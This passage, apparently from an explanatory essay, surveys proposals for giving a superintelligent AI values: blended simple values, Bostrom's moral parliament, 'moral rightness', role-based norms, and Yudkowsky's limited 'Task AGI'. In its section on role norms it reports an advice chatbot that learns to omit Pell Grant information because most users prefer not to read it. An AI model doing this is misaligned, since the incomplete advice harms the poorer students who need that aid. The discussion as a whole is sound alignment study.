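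"Adequate" may also be too low a standard. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and asks what share of the futures in which humanity survives would reach that level. If the share is small, as the title suggests, most of Armstrong's acceptable outcomes could fall below it, though they would still be far better than a universe full of paperclips.

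### More ingredients

Two goals may not be enough. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, proposes blending many simple ones, and illustrates the idea with a decision that the economist Howard Raiffa faced between Columbia and Harvard. Petersen's scores are invented:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Columbia wins the unweighted total by 20 to 19. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61, and with weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Petersen doesn't think the choice of weights is arbitrary, because people worry about such decisions as if one answer really were better for them. He takes this as a sign that the three simple values point to something more complex, such as happiness, that people can't define directly.

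An AI might arrive at a complex value in the same way. Petersen would reward it not only for smiles but also for laughter, contented sighs, reports of happiness, certain brain scans and the absence of coercion, with rules about how these signals must fit together. The simplest explanation for why the signals usually occur together is that people are happy, so the AI might come to aim at happiness itself.

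Petersen calls the main difficulty the "recipe problem". Nobody knows which simple values, in which proportions, would produce the right complex one. Cooks find recipes by trial and error, but a designer who makes an error with a superintelligence may not get a second try. Yudkowsky's objection to short lists also applies. If human psychology has 245 drives and the designer makes rough copies of ten, the AI will ignore the other 235 wherever they conflict with the ten.

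### Letting moral theories bargain

Bostrom's parliament was originally meant for choosing between moral theories, and a designer who uses it that way can hedge between them without a common scale. Suppose the designer gives preference utilitarianism a probability of 60 per cent, hedonistic utilitarianism 30 per cent and a theory of absolute rights 10 per cent. The theories' delegates get 60, 30 and 10 tokens to distribute across ten issues. If the two utilitarian delegates spread their tokens evenly, they put 6 + 3 = 9 against a ban on torture. The rights delegate puts all 10 on the ban and wins.

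With a weighted average, the designer would have to say how many units of happiness a violated right is worth. If the answer is "infinitely many", the least probable theory decides everything. That theory can't do so in the parliament, because its delegate runs out of tokens. But the designer still has to choose the issues, and the two utilitarian delegates could outbid the rights delegate if they moved a few tokens from other issues.

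The parliament hedges against the designer's own uncertainty, but other people might give the same theories very different probabilities. If it is based on her moral beliefs alone, she is still choosing for everybody, even if she is modest about those beliefs.

### Asking the AI what is right

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers telling the AI to do what is morally right and leaving the choice of moral theory to it. *Superintelligence 24* (KatjaGrace, 2015), a post for a reading group on the book, points out that this "moral rightness" option works only if there are moral facts. The designers could tell the AI to do something else if it concludes that there are none. If moral facts do exist, the option avoids some of CEV's complications. The AI wouldn't need to combine anyone's preferences, and a selfish majority couldn't make it act cruelly.

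But the right thing might be terrible for us. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, the AI might turn the whole accessible universe, including us, into computers that run pleasant experiences, because human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom would rather keep the Milky Way for humans and other creatures and let the AI convert the remaining hundred billion or so galaxies. This would lose only a tiny fraction of the total pleasure.

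The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied that fractions are irrelevant, because the designer's choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way. A preserve there might mean 10²⁴ beings living well instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. For each being in the preserve, about 10²¹ happier ones would never exist. Häggström can't see how somebody who puts great weight on morality could choose that.

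If hedonistic utilitarianism is certainly true, Häggström is right, because under that theory what matters is how much pleasure and suffering there is. The preserve makes more sense as a bargain between delegates for different theories, because the hedonistic delegate gives up about a hundred-billionth of what it wants and the others get a whole galaxy. One member of the reading group suggested giving different galaxies to different moral systems, but noted that some are incompatible even in separate galaxies. Under a theory that condemns suffering everywhere, a galaxy devoted to noble struggle is wrong however far away it is.

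Bostrom also considers a less demanding option, "moral permissibility", in which the AI follows humanity's extrapolated wishes as long as it does nothing morally wrong. This helps if it is sometimes permissible to do less than the best. But under the hedonistic theory in Bostrom's example, an act is permissible only if no other act would produce a better balance of pleasure over suffering. Setting aside the preserve would then be wrong, and the AI would act as it would under moral rightness.

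KatjaGrace doubts that moral rightness is needed as a separate option. To the extent that people care about objective morality, an AI that follows their extrapolated wishes will look into what morality requires. The two options differ when people would learn the moral facts and not care. An AI following CEV would then do what people want, while an AI designed to do what is morally right would act on the moral facts, even if they required everyone's death.

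### Norms for each role

All these designs still need one ranking of possible futures. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions three assumptions behind that approach: that human behaviour approximately maximises expected utility, that a utility or reward function can represent human preferences, and that preferences adequately represent human values. It proposes instead that an AI follow norms people could agree on for the role it fills.

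The chatbot that advises high school students learns to leave out the Pell Grant because most of its users don't want to read about it. If the developer keeps preferences as the target, they have to measure how much more the grant matters to poor students than leaving it out matters to rich ones. They could instead start from the adviser's role and ask what rule for advisers students, parents and schools would accept. These groups might well agree that an adviser should tell students about any aid they may qualify for, even though they would disagree about what makes a good life.

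This is close to contractualism in moral philosophy, which judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A contractualist usually compares people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. Adding them up can justify torturing one person to mildly entertain eight billion spectators. But no single spectator's complaint about banning the spectacle is nearly as strong as the victim's complaint about allowing it, so a contractualist would ban it. This still requires a judgment about whose complaint is stronger, but a rough judgment is enough in a case like this.

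Role norms suit systems with familiar jobs. A tutor, a medical assistant and a negotiator can follow different rules, and people can revise the rules for one without redesigning the others. A superintelligence that could reshape the galaxy has no familiar job, so people have no settled expectations about how it should behave. The designer would also have to decide who takes part in the agreement. Hens and people who don't exist yet can't negotiate, so someone has to speak for them or leave them out. If people can't agree on a norm, the designer needs a rule for disagreement and must again choose between voting, bargaining and adding up preferences.

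### A limited AI first

In his later account, Yudkowsky no longer recommends CEV for anyone's first advanced AI. CEV gives the AI an open-ended mission to pursue by itself, and that mission is partly defined by what people would want it to be. Even "know more" and "extrapolate a human" are complicated, value-laden ideas. Yudkowsky expects that designers would first need to build an AI that can learn goals, then teach it to do what they know they mean, and only then tell it to carry out CEV. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of working, the chance of all three working would be about 73 per cent.

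He thinks that if human-level AI is twenty years away or less, it would be wiser to start with a "Task AGI", a system that carries out a limited job and stops. The job would be a relatively simple "pivotal act" that removes the immediate danger from other projects' AIs. People would agree in advance to attempt CEV afterwards.

A limited AI avoids many of the difficulties because it doesn't have to rank every possible future. An AI that designs a vaccine doesn't need a theory of population ethics or a common scale for Chris's and Dorothy's wishes. People can stop it, look at what it has done and change its instructions, so a mistaken design does less harm. It should also stop when any authorised person tells it to, without first weighing everyone's preferences, and even a preference utilitarian has reason to want that from a first system.

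People may find it easier to agree on using CEV later than to agree on values now. Yudkowsky compares this to a disagreement between two scientists, one of whom thinks an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams while the other thinks it is a million times lighter. Neither wants an AI that assumes the other's figure, and a figure in between would satisfy neither. But both might accept an AI that works out the mass from evidence. Similarly, people who expect their extrapolated wishes to differ could agree to extrapolate everyone's while the answer is still unknown. The comparison also counts against compromises like Armstrong's, since both sides may consider an average of their answers wrong.

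But unlike the scientists, a believer in absolute rights and a preference utilitarian may not agree on what would settle their dispute. Either might reject extrapolation if they expected the answer to favour the other side.

Postponing the decision also gives somebody a lot of power. A limited AI that can stop every dangerous rival project can probably stop harmless ones as well, and the people who choose its tasks may come to like choosing them. Yudkowsky wants commitments, or checks and balances, in place before the AI exists, so that whoever controls it later still works on CEV. He doesn't describe what these would be. A government or company that had just become the world's most powerful organisation would have to keep a promise nobody else could enforce.
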